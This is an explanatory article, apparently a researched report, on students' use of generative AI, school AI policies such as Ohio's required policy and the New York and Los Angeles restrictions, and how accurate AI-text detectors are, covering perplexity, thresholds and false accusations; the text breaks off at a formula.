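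The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* is harder to explain. One in five students said they always or usually use AI, but 74% believed their peers use it that often. If the self-reports were right, the typical student would not use AI frequently, and most respondents would be overestimating their peers' use. Similarly, 78% said they always or usually follow AI policies, while 80% thought their peers follow them only sometimes or less often.

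Students' answers about themselves and their estimates of others may both be biased. People tend to give respectable answers about themselves, which pollsters call social desirability bias. This can happen even in an anonymous survey, because people like to think well of themselves. Someone who copied two answers in a semester may decide that this doesn't count. When students estimate what others do, they draw on what they notice, and they see classmates boasting about a chatbot essay more often than classmates quietly writing their own. News stories about cheating add to the impression that it is common. Students may also assume that others behave as they do. In Pew's survey, 76% of the teens who used chatbots for schoolwork thought cheating was a regular occurrence, compared with 59% of all teens, although users may know more users.

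The order of the questions could matter too. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon asked students about their peers before asking about themselves. A student who has just said that everyone copies might find it easier to admit copying, or might want to appear different from their peers. For these reasons, the true rate of copying among undergraduates is probably above 8%, but the survey provides no evidence that it is near 50%, and choosing a figure halfway between the two would be a guess.

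If students do overestimate how much their peers use AI, that belief may affect their own use. In the national sample, 39% said they felt they had to use AI because their peers did. Among Dartmouth's undergraduates, 40% said the same, compared with only 14% of its incoming students, who were surveyed before they arrived.

Whether a question asks about "students" or "me" may also affect RAND's finding about critical thinking. In December 2025, 67% of its respondents said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% in February. Among those who did not use AI, 78% said so, compared with 60% of those who did. Among girls and women, the figure was 75%, compared with 59% of boys and men, though they used AI just as much.

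Common Sense Media asked users about themselves instead. Only 38% agreed that they come up with fewer ideas of their own because AI is available, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments. Two-thirds said AI helps them understand their schoolwork and not just finish it faster. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because having fewer ideas is a narrower complaint than harm to critical thinking. Neither survey tested anyone's thinking. Schwartz raised this limitation of RAND's result with Prothero, saying that "just thinking it harms your critical thinking isn't proof."

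## How many schools have rules on AI

DeJager's 33% and 29% are shares of staff, so they cannot confirm a headline about schools. The School Pulse Panel, a monthly survey of public schools by the US Department of Education's National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), comes closer. In December 2024 it asked about written policies on students' use of AI, and 1,490 schools took part. *More than Half of Public School Leaders Say Cell Phones Hurt* (2025), an NCES press release mostly about phones, reports that 31% of school leaders said their school or district had such a policy. Another 18% said there was none but knew of plans for one, 30% said there was none and knew of no plans, and 20% did not know.

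The figure "3 in 10 schools" was about right for the end of 2024, 19 months before Fortune used it. NCES does not appear to have published a newer one. The main uncertainty is the 20% of school leaders who did not know whether their school had a policy. If all of those schools had one, the true share would be 51% instead of 31%. But leaders who don't know of a policy are unlikely to be enforcing it, so 31% may be the more useful figure in practice.

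Child Trends, a research organization, broke down the same data by school level and found that 43% of high schools had a written policy, compared with 29% of middle schools and 27% of elementary schools. Fortune's 84% describes high school students, so 43% would have been the fairer comparison.

### Newer surveys of principals

*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 principals, including private school principals, between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 58% said they had no written policy on generative AI, so at most 42% had one.

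The two surveys don't establish that the share of schools with an AI policy grew from 31% to 42% in a year. Only 48% of leaders in the federal survey said they had no policy, so the share reporting no policy also rose between the surveys. Whether policies became more common depends on how the leaders who didn't know would have answered if pressed.

Campos and Singleton also had a low response, with fewer than 2% of the more than 70,000 schools on their list taking part. Principals interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Campos and Singleton weighted the answers to match schools nationally and offered some principals, chosen at random, a guaranteed payment, which raised response rates by 35% to 47%. The differences they found between types of school stayed much the same with the more reluctant principals included. This makes those differences more credible but doesn't directly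 test the 58% figure.

RAND's surveys of educators give better evidence of growth. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) found that 18% of principals reported any guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year. In RAND's 2025 survey, 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy on AI use, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). Even if the questions' wording changed somewhat, that alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point rise.

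In the same 2025 survey, 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic integrity. The 11-point gap between principals and teachers may be partly due to policies that teachers don't know about. But the teachers' question was also narrower, so a principal would count a policy that covers only privacy and approved software, while a teacher would not.

Two 2026 surveys compared by American Courant, an opinion site, show a wider gap. About a third of 545 teachers told NPR and the polling company Ipsos that their school had formal guidelines on how students may use AI. Nearly 80% of district technology leaders told the Consortium for School Networking, their professional association, that they had AI guidelines. American Courant concludes that policies exist but teachers can't find them. That is probably partly right, since 60% of the educators in Langreo's article thought their district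 had not made its AI policies clear to students. But technology leaders may count rules about which software staff can install as "guidelines", and districts whose technology leaders answer such surveys may not be typical.

### From 30% to 80%

The College Board's survey of high school and district administrators in June 2025 shows how far the answer moves with the definition. Adair and colleagues report that 364 of them answered a question about student use of generative AI:

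- 39% did not allow it
- 19% allowed it and had no policy
- 13% encouraged it in all classes
- 16% left the policy to individual teachers
- 12% left it to departments or grade levels

Only the 19% clearly had no rule of any kind. Adding up the other four groups gives 80%.

| What counts as having a rule | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy on students' AI use | 31% | public school leaders, December 2024 (NCES) |
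| A written policy on generative AI | at most 42% | principals, winter 2025–26 (Campos and Singleton) |
| A school or district policy on AI | 45% | principals, 2025 (RAND, from eSchool News) |
| One rule for everybody, either a ban or encouragement in all classes | 52% | high school and district administrators, June 2025 (Adair and colleagues) |
| The same, plus rules set by departments or grade levels | 64% | the same administrators |
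| The same, plus rules left to each teacher | 80% | the same administrators |

The 80% is close to an upper limit on the share of schools with AI rules. The College Board first asked administrators whether their school or district allowed generative AI. Only those who said yes were then asked what type of policy they had, with "none" as a possible answer. A ban that a principal announced at an assembly but never wrote down therefore counts the same as a school board's formal ban. Leaving the policy to teachers also counts as having one, even if the teachers never set any rules. With 364 answers, the margin of error would be about 4 points even if the sample were random.

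The 39% who did not allow AI is also much higher than other surveys suggest. Campos and Singleton found that 48% of principals encouraged student use within rules and 46% discouraged it without banning it, which leaves about 6% for everything else, including bans. The gap may be partly because high schools are stricter than elementary schools, or because the surveys were at least six months apart. I suspect the main reason is the wording, since a principal who discourages AI could answer "no" when asked whether the school allows it. In the College Board's own survey of about 100 principals in December 2024, only 8% said their school network blocked all generative AI tools.

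By Campos and Singleton's numbers, 48% of schools encourage AI use within rules and at most 42% have a written policy, so at least 6% have rules but no written policy. The true share is probably larger, because some schools with a written policy discourage AI.

### How a rule can exist without a policy

Suppose an English teacher writes "no AI on this essay" at the top of an assignment. The school's honor code already forbids students to hand in work that isn't theirs, so a student who pastes in a chatbot's essay has broken a rule, and the teacher can lower the grade. But the school board hasn't voted on an AI policy, so the principal could truthfully tell NCES that the school has no written one, even if the student told a pollster, also truthfully, that a teacher had set expectations.

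Children's answers fit this picture. The three-quarters of children who told Common Sense Media in March 2026 that they had heard rules on AI could have heard them from their school or from a teacher, as Prothero reports in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (2026). Only one teacher has to speak up for a child to say yes. If a student has six teachers and each has a one-in-five chance of mentioning AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Three-quarters of students could therefore have heard a rule while four in five teachers had given none. (Teachers in one school influence each other, so the real arithmetic is messier.)

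Fewer children had received guidance beyond the rule itself. In the same survey, 56% said their school had discussed how to use AI safely, and 51% said they had learned from a teacher or their school how to judge whether an AI's information was accurate. Only about a third of the middle and high school students RAND surveyed knew of a schoolwide rule.

Teachers often work from informal advice themselves. In February and March 2026, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 2,069 public school teachers what guidance administrators had given them on using AI for ten teaching-related tasks. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports that 18% had received some formal guidance, 48% only informal guidance and 34% none. These figures cover teachers' own use of AI, such as for grading, and a school could be vague about that but strict with students. But Education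 Week (2026) says that teachers are left to decide individually whether and how to use AI, so they probably don't have much clearer instructions about homework.

An informal rule works well enough until a student breaks it. The student may then say that the teacher never mentioned AI, or that the class next door allowed it, and the school has to show what the student should have known. This became an issue in a court case in Hingham, Massachusetts. Teachers also have to enforce informal rules by themselves. Chalkbeat's *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026) opens with Paige Wyatt, a high school English teacher who heard plenty from administrators about planning lessons with AI but never got the help she wanted with catching and stopping students who cheated with it. Her students did so often enough that she paid for detection tools herself.

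### New laws and bans in 2026

The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), which the legislature passed as part of the state budget, required every school district to adopt a formal policy on the use of AI by July 1, 2026. The requirement also covers STEM schools and community schools, Ohio's name for charter schools, but not private schools. A district may write its own policy or adopt a model from the state education department.

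WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026) credits Ohio with being first, although a 2024 Tennessee law also required school boards to adopt AI policies. Ohio's two-paragraph provision requires the state's model policy to address appropriate use by students and staff, but it sets no minimum content for a district's own policy and no penalty for missing the deadline. A one-sentence ban would seem to satisfy it. By late September, Haq (2026), in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?*, found that each district was carrying out the requirement differently.

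Every survey in the table predates the Ohio deadline, so the national share of schools with a policy has presumably risen since. Ohio alone can't have raised it much, because the state has about 3.5% of the US population. If 60% of its schools had no policy before, full compliance would add about 2 points to the national figure.

Other states mostly offer advice. *K-12 AI Policy Compared* (Kessler, 2026) describes very different approaches in Ohio, Florida, California and Maryland. EdSurge's *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, a review of published policies, found that legal mandates appear to get districts to adopt policies more reliably than advice does. It also found that fewer than a third of districts and schools had published a policy with a formal framework, defined uses and training for staff. This is another figure of about three in ten, but the standard is demanding,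 since a district with only a short written ban would not meet it.

In September 2026, the country's two largest school districts went further than a written policy. New York City's one-year moratorium bars software with student-facing generative AI from programs for two-year-olds through eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrollment. High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Up to 50,000 of them can join one of five pilot programs, each with a time limit. For example, students can use one math tool for up to 20 minutes a week in class, but not for homework.

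The city made exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and career courses such as computer science. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* allows staff to plan lessons with AI but not to use it for grading or for decisions about promotion and graduation. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and outside experts will recommend what to do next in April 2027.

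Los Angeles restricted generative AI for all students for the 2026–27 school year. Previously, K-12 Dive reports, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after completing a digital citizenship course and reading the district's rules. As recently as June, the school board had voted for strict limits on screen time but none on AI, and had set up a committee to propose an AI policy by the following year, according to LAist. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that groups of parents, teachers and other residents pushed for the restrictions in both cities.

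These bans mostly concern the tools schools give children to use. New York's rules cover software in classrooms and after-school programs, but they don't address a seventh grader using ChatGPT at home to write a book report. That student's use of AI still depends mainly on the rules on the assignment sheet.

### What Ohio's model policy requires

The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) is a useful example because many districts can adopt it by filling in their name. The department published the ten-clause document on December 30, 2025, a day before its own deadline, and told districts they could use it as written or adapt it.

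| Clause | What a district commits to |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Prepare students for AI, with consistent expectations and a process for approving tools |
| 2. Definitions | Treat chatbots as generative AI, but not autocomplete or spelling and grammar suggestions |
| 3. AI literacy | Teach all students and educators about AI |
| 4. Stakeholders | Run a working group of teachers, students, board members, local businesses and colleges, and keep parents informed |
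| 5. Privacy | Vet AI tools for data security and respect their age limits |
| 6. Buying tools | Check each tool's cost, accessibility and fit with the district's goals |
| 7. Ethics | Keep people at the center of decisions, and have users check AI output and be open about using it |
| 8. Acceptable use | Have teachers state what each assignment allows, and forbid unapproved tools |
| 9. Academic integrity | Allow AI to support students' work but not replace it, and require citation |
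| 10. Review | Update the policy as the technology changes |

Clause 8 matters most for homework. It makes acceptable use depend on the grade, the subject and the assignment, and asks teachers to state their expectations, including how students should cite AI, in the syllabus and assignment instructions where relevant. It also bars teachers from assigning work that needs a tool the district can't provide, so students don't need to pay for a better chatbot to do the work. A district that adopts the model would count as having a formal policy in DeJager's survey, but it might well answer in the College Board's survey that it leaves the rules to teachers.

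When a tenth grader writes an essay on *Macbeth*, fixing commas with a word processor's grammar checker doesn't count as using generative AI under clause 2. Clause 9 gives brainstorming and feedback as examples of acceptable support, but the essay has to reflect the student's own understanding and cite any AI help. Clause 8 lets the teacher say whether the essay allows brainstorming with a chatbot, but it also forbids tools the district hasn't approved. If ChatGPT isn't on the approved list, a student who brainstorms with it breaks the policy, even though clause 9 permits brainstorming. A district that doesn't publish a clear list will confuse students about brainstorming, the use they are most likely to think is fine.

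The model policy gives the least detail on what happens after an accusation. Under it, a district "should specify procedures for investigating and addressing suspected misuse", in line with its existing policies on academic integrity. If a board adopts that sentence unchanged and its older policies don't cover AI, it will have promised a procedure it doesn't have. KJK's *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) warns about this kind of gap in general, arguing that the model makes a district compliant but not safe, and finds the widest gap in special education. The model includes special education staff in the working group and suggests that districts may want to update their special education policies separately. KJK is a law firm paid to advise on such matters, so it has a reason to stress the gaps, but the lack of a procedure is clear from the model's text.

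### One rule or many

One argument for a uniform rule is that students wouldn't have to keep track of each teacher's policy. If a student has six teachers, and two forbid chatbots, one encourages them and three have said nothing, the student can break a rule by doing in one class what another allows. A uniform rule also gives a teacher like Wyatt something to point to when a parent objects. In Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025), the RAND economist Christopher Doss says ground rules "really need to be there" because AI can be such a powerful complement to learning. After its student survey, RAND advised principals and district leaders to tell students explicitly when they can and can't use AI, K-12 Dive reported.

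Leaving schools to set their own rules also seems to favor some students over others. Kaufman and colleagues found that 18% of principals had guidance in 2023–24, ranging from 13% in the poorest schools to 25% in the richest. Campos and Singleton combined written policies, training, AI tutoring and four other measures into an index, and schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower on it. The gap was small, with scores falling about a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in disadvantage. Among public schools, district size accounted for about a third of the gap, while spending per student explained little. District size may matter because a large district can pay someone to write one policy for 50 schools. That is an argument for a state template, which would give a small district most of the same benefit for free.

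Whether AI does harm depends on the task. A chatbot that explains a chemical reaction may help a student who is stuck, but using it to write a French composition defeats the purpose of the assignment. The teacher knows that purpose better than a district office, which usually doesn't know it at all. Adair and colleagues suggest that schools delegate these decisions to teachers because teachers' comfort with AI varies by subject, and because a school may want ninth graders to practice basic skills and seniors to learn the tools they will meet after graduation. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, sees a good argument for turning off the most problematic AI features, but prefers policies made by schools or communities to one mandate for a district as varied as New York or Los Angeles.

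Broad rules are also hard to apply. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) quotes Victor Lee of Stanford University on how hard it is to separate generative AI from everything else, since search engines, slide software and translation apps now include it. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, which are hard to avoid reading. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that wants caution about AI in schools, says giving up on a ban because AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument." She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. She may be right, but that would help with software the district buys, not with a chatbot on a student's phone.

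None of these surveys compares how much students learn, or how often they cheat, under the two arrangements. A district could choose the approved tools and set the procedure after an accusation, where fairness and consistency matter most. Teachers could decide when students may use AI on an assignment, since what an essay is meant to teach varies from class to class. Ohio's model divides the work roughly this way, but it has no default rule for when a teacher says nothing about AI. A district could add one, such as barring chatbots on graded work unless the assignment allows them. The student with six teachers would then know the rule in the three classes where nobody had mentioned AI.

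## How AI detectors work and how often they are wrong

DeJager's article gives error rates of up to 50% and 100% for AI detectors, based on a 2023 test of early tools. The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but they still have trouble with text that a student and a chatbot wrote together.

### From a text to a score

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) explains that a chatbot's essay usually has no original to compare it with, so a detector has to rely on how the text is written.

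One method measures how predictable the words are. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, reads the essay and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. After "Romeo and Juliet are two young," it would give "lovers" a high probability and "accountants" a very low one. The detector then combines the probabilities into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

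Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the essay's n words. If every word had a 1-in-10 chance of coming next, the perplexity is 10, and if every word had a 1-in-50 chance, it is 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has a low perplexity. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies through the text, since people tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones. But many people write predictably too, especially in a five-paragraph essay for ninth grade English.

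The model that measures the text doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. Hao used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure essays by GPT-4 and GPT-5, because most newer models don't give outsiders the probabilities needed. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) describes another method, DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and checks whether the model gives the changed versions a lower probability. If it does, the original probably came from a model.

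The other main approach is to train a classifier. Developers collect many texts, label each one as human or AI, and adjust a program until it usually predicts the right label. They can give the program a list of features to weigh, such as perplexity, or use a neural network that learns patterns from the raw text. According to Hao, the neural network is usually slightly more accurate, but its results come without an explanation, and it may do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of writing. A student who asks why the detector flagged an essay may get no useful answer.

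Commercial detectors use different methods. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes Pangram and Originality.ai as trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's developers say that, to reduce false positives, they repeatedly retrain it on the human-written texts it is most likely to mistake for AI writing.

A chatbot's maker could also add a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that a checking program can find later. This works only if the maker cooperates, so text without a watermark may still have come from a chatbot.

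### The threshold

A detector usually gives a text a score from 0 to 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it counts as AI-written. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that score at or above the threshold, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that score below it. Raising the threshold never increases the false-positive rate or reduces the false-negative rate.

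In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four AI detectors, including Pangram. At a threshold of 0.1, Pangram wrongly flagged about 2 of 1,992 human passages and missed 0.5% of the passages by GPT-4.1. At 0.9, it flagged no human passages but missed 1.6% of GPT-4.1's. They suggest that a school or company first decide how many false positives it can accept, then set each detector's threshold to stay under that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector they judged still good at catching AI text.

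Teachers usually see a score such as "98% AI-generated." *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, lists three things this could mean: the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI's. None of these has to match the chance that the student is guilty. In Jabarian and Imas's data, GPTZero's false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. About 14 human passages scored above 0.9 and almost no others scored above 0.1, so when GPTZero was wrong about a human text, it nearly always gave a very high score.

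### The 2023 test of 14 tools

DeJager's figures come from Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. (The 61.3% false-positive rate for non-native English writers, which DeJager also cites, comes from a different study.) Nine researchers each prepared six documents, for a total of 54:

- one that they wrote in English
- one that they wrote in another language, such as Czech or Spanish, and put through translation software
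- two that ChatGPT wrote
- one that ChatGPT wrote and the researcher then edited
- one that ChatGPT wrote and other software then paraphrased

None of the human-written documents had ever been online, so they could not have been in any language model's training data. The researchers ran all 54 documents through 14 tools in the spring of 2023, which gave 756 results.

The tools reported their results in different ways, so the researchers sorted the results into five categories. A human text rated 80% to 100% human was a true negative, and one rated 20% human or less was a false positive. The categories in between were partially true negative, unclear and partially false positive. For AI texts, they used the same scale in reverse. They counted both full and partial false positives as false accusations, assuming that a teacher would accuse a student after either.

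| Documents | Average error across the 14 tools |
|---|---|
| Human, written in English | 2.4% flagged as AI |
| Human, translated by software | 11.1% flagged as AI |
| ChatGPT, unedited (two sets) | 19.8% and 21.4% missed |
| ChatGPT, edited by a person | 51.6% missed |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by software | 71.4% missed |

Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable." Turnitin, which many schools already used to check for plagiarism, ranked first. It flagged no human text and caught all 18 unedited ChatGPT texts, but missed 4 of the 9 edited ones and 6 of the 9 paraphrased ones. The company had offered the researchers access and knew they were testing its tool, so it had a chance to prepare that the makers of the free tools did not.

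### Did detectors misfire as often as they worked?

DeJager reports the study's figures correctly and says that the extremes depend on the tool. But a reader who sees "as high as 50%" and "as high as 100%" in one sentence could easily conclude that detectors are wrong about as often as they are right, which the study doesn't support.

GPTZero had the highest false-positive rate, 50% (9 of 18 human documents), and the lowest miss rate (3 of 36 AI texts). Content at Scale labeled every text as human, so it flagged no human documents but missed all 36 AI texts. No tool did badly on both measures. The two tools differed roughly as they would if GPTZero had a low threshold for flagging text as AI and Content at Scale had a high one.

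Six of the nine flagged documents behind GPTZero's 50% had gone through translation software. According to the published scores, all nine got the verdict that the text "may include parts written by AI," which is milder than GPTZero's verdict that AI probably wrote all of it. The milder verdict is arguably right for a text that software translated into English. On documents written in English, GPTZero flagged 3 of 9, and the other 13 tools together flagged none of 117.

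The average error rate is more useful than the worst case for judging detectors in general. The tools made 55 errors in 378 tests, or about 15%, on the English originals and the unedited ChatGPT texts. They made 224 errors in 756 tests, or about 30%, on all six kinds of document. The rate was higher because half the documents had been translated, edited or paraphrased. Content at Scale accounted for much of the 20% miss rate on unedited ChatGPT text, and the other 13 tools missed about 15%.

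But the study was too small to prove that any tool was safe. A tool that flagged 0 of 18 human documents could still wrongly flag 15% of human writing overall, which would be far too high for a school. With so small a sample, GPTZero's true false-positive rate could have been anywhere from about 26% to 74%. The study gave good grounds in 2023 for not punishing a student based on a detector's score, but it is weak evidence about the tools the same companies sell now.

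### Newer tests on plain text

Jabarian and Imas, both at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews. They had four chatbot models write a matching passage for each, then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and one free one. Their best-known results use thresholds they tuned for each genre on the same passages, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. The table below uses their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

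Epoch AI used newer models and the detector versions available in June 2026. It took 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 established writers, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages from short prompts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, includes a smaller check with 200 human texts and 200 by three recent models. The largest test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), uses about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, including some student essays. One of its authors works for Pangram.

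| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
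| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover the four models that wrote the AI passages. Originality.ai's 37% is for Claude Opus 4.

GPTZero has clearly improved since 2023, when it flagged a third of the English originals. Epoch AI also counted "mixed" verdicts on human texts as errors, and GPTZero gave none, so the improvement probably doesn't come from counting only firm verdicts. Originality.ai has been less consistent. Of the 19 human passages it flagged in Epoch AI's test, 16 were fiction.

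The free detector in Jabarian and Imas's test, a classifier trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written at a threshold of 0.5. A detector built for GPT-2's output had ranked third among the 14 tools tested in 2023. A teacher who searches for a free AI detector can't easily tell which kind of detector a website uses.

Most of these texts are by professional writers, which makes them a poor match for tenth grade homework. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested GPTZero on somewhat closer material, the application essays for a US master's program from 2020 to 2025. It flagged virtually nobody in the three admissions cycles before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT. Each applicant had submitted five essays and counted as flagged if any one of them was, so the error rate per essay must have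 been even lower. The study counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts, and a teacher who acts on weaker ones could see more errors.

None of these newer tests included Turnitin. It did best in 2023 and may well have improved since, but a school that uses it can't assume the tool matches Pangram's results.

The companies' own figures need similar care. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that detection companies advertise accuracy rates of up to 99.6% and calls these figures largely unverified. In 2023, four companies each claimed to be the best on the market. Independent tests now support a false-positive rate below 1% for Pangram and GPTZero on human text from before ChatGPT, but they don't support a single accuracy figure for any product, because accuracy depends on the texts tested.

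### Asking a chatbot

Some teachers ask a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay instead of using a detector. Hao calls this highly unreliable, which was true of older models. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged whether a person or AI had written a text 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 got 94% right on the same sample. Gemini 4 Carbon, tested on the full collection, caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged 1 of the 9,687 human ones, which is about as good as Pangram.

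The choice of chatbot still matters a lot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another current model, wrongly flagged about 14% of the human texts in the sample. Desai and colleagues also used a long prompt that required each model to list its evidence and quote the text before giving a verdict, which raised one model's accuracy on some judgments by more than 10 points. A teacher who pastes in an essay and types "did AI write this?" may get worse results.

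People can sometimes spot AI text too. Fortune (2025) reports that heavy users of AI writing tools have proved good at it, though few people have that skill. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study were less accurate than commercial detectors. Given one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written and one that it classed as human, they would have correctly identified the first about 70% of the time.

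### When a new model comes out

Because a classifier learns from examples, it can miss text from a chatbot released after it was trained. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models, released from June 2023 to August 2026, each rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts (summaries of scientific papers) from before ChatGPT. Then they trained detectors on text from a company's older models and tested them on text from its next one, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

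For 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. Detection fell to 27% for GPT-5 and to 4% for the newest model in the study. These two models also showed the largest changes in vocabulary from their predecessors, which may explain the drop. Detectors can therefore work well for several releases and then fail suddenly at the next, rather than getting worse gradually.

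Retraining helps, but it involves a tradeoff between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human writing. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model, the detectors together caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts, because each one added a few false positives. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites.

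Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI rewrites it labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for the newest model. In Epoch AI's test, the same version of Pangram (3.3.2) missed none of the 297 plain AI passages. The two results are compatible because Epoch AI's models wrote about 500 words from a short prompt, while Nakajima and Mizuno's models reworked a short technical text whose content came from a person. When Epoch AI had its models imitate a particular author's style, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages.

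Pangram's makers retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026. Desai and colleagues tested its successor, 4.1, with encouraging results, but many of the AI texts in the public collections they used came from older models. The low false-positive rates look fairly secure because a new chatbot doesn't immediately change how people write. The miss rates, however, could change with any new chatbot.

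### When the student wrote part of it

All the low error rates so far are for texts with one author, but homework often has more than one. A student may write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve the style.

For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had a chatbot polish 642 published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 before polishing. After polishing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. For polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Karr and colleagues see a danger to students who use AI only to tidy up their own work. Nakajima and Mizuno, who studied much the same kind of text, count a flag as a success and no flag as a miss.

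Both are reasonable, because whether the flag is an error depends on the rule about AI use. If the teacher banned AI altogether, the detector has caught a violation. Under a policy like Ohio's model, which lets AI support students' work but not replace it, the same flag could lead to a false accusation. Karr and colleagues asked the chatbot to do more than fix grammar, so their figures probably overstate the risk for a student who uses AI only to correct spelling and commas.

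Desai and colleagues left Pangram's results on AI-polished text out of their comparison because their collections and Pangram define AI writing differently. The collections count a human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, even if the edit changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. A school that buys a detector therefore relies on the company's definition of AI writing, which may not match the school's own policy.

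Gehring and Paaßen tested whether a detector could enforce a policy that allows some AI help. They took 916 student essays from before ChatGPT, 75 of them by US students in grades 6 to 12, and created versions with increasing AI involvement, from light corrections to essays that AI wrote from the assignment alone. When only untouched student work counted as acceptable, four detectors developed by researchers separated acceptable from unacceptable essays fairly well. Gehring and Paaßen then counted AI-revised student essays as acceptable too, and set the threshold to flag no more than 5% of acceptable essays. The share of unacceptable essays that the detectors caught dropped sharply, often to nearly zero. The AI-revised essays scored so much like the fully AI-written ones that no threshold could separate them. Commercial detectors might do better, but Karr and colleagues' results suggest that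 they have the same problem.

An unflagged essay may still be AI-written, because some software rewrites AI text to disguise it. Detectors' results on such text vary widely. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram caught nearly all of the longer disguised passages. In Karr and colleagues' test, which used different rewriting software and a newer version of Pangram, both commercial detectors missed more than 96% of the disguised text. Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who openly polishes an essay with AI may be more likely to be punished than one who sets out to cheat.

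### How many flagged students are innocent

A false-positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of honest essays. It does not mean that 95% of flagged students are guilty, because the share of flagged essays that are honest also depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that AI wrote.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays. AI wrote 200 of them, and the detector catches 80% of those, or 160. Students wrote the other 800 themselves.

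| False-positive rate | Honest essays flagged | All essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 560 | 71% |
| 5% | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| 1% | 8 | 168 | 5% |

At the worst false-positive rate from the 2023 test, most of the accused students would be innocent. At 5%, one in five would be innocent, which is still far too many if a flag alone leads to a zero. In all three cases, the detector misses 40 AI-written essays.

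The general formula, with b for the base rate, c for the share of AI essays caught and f for the false-positive rate, is:

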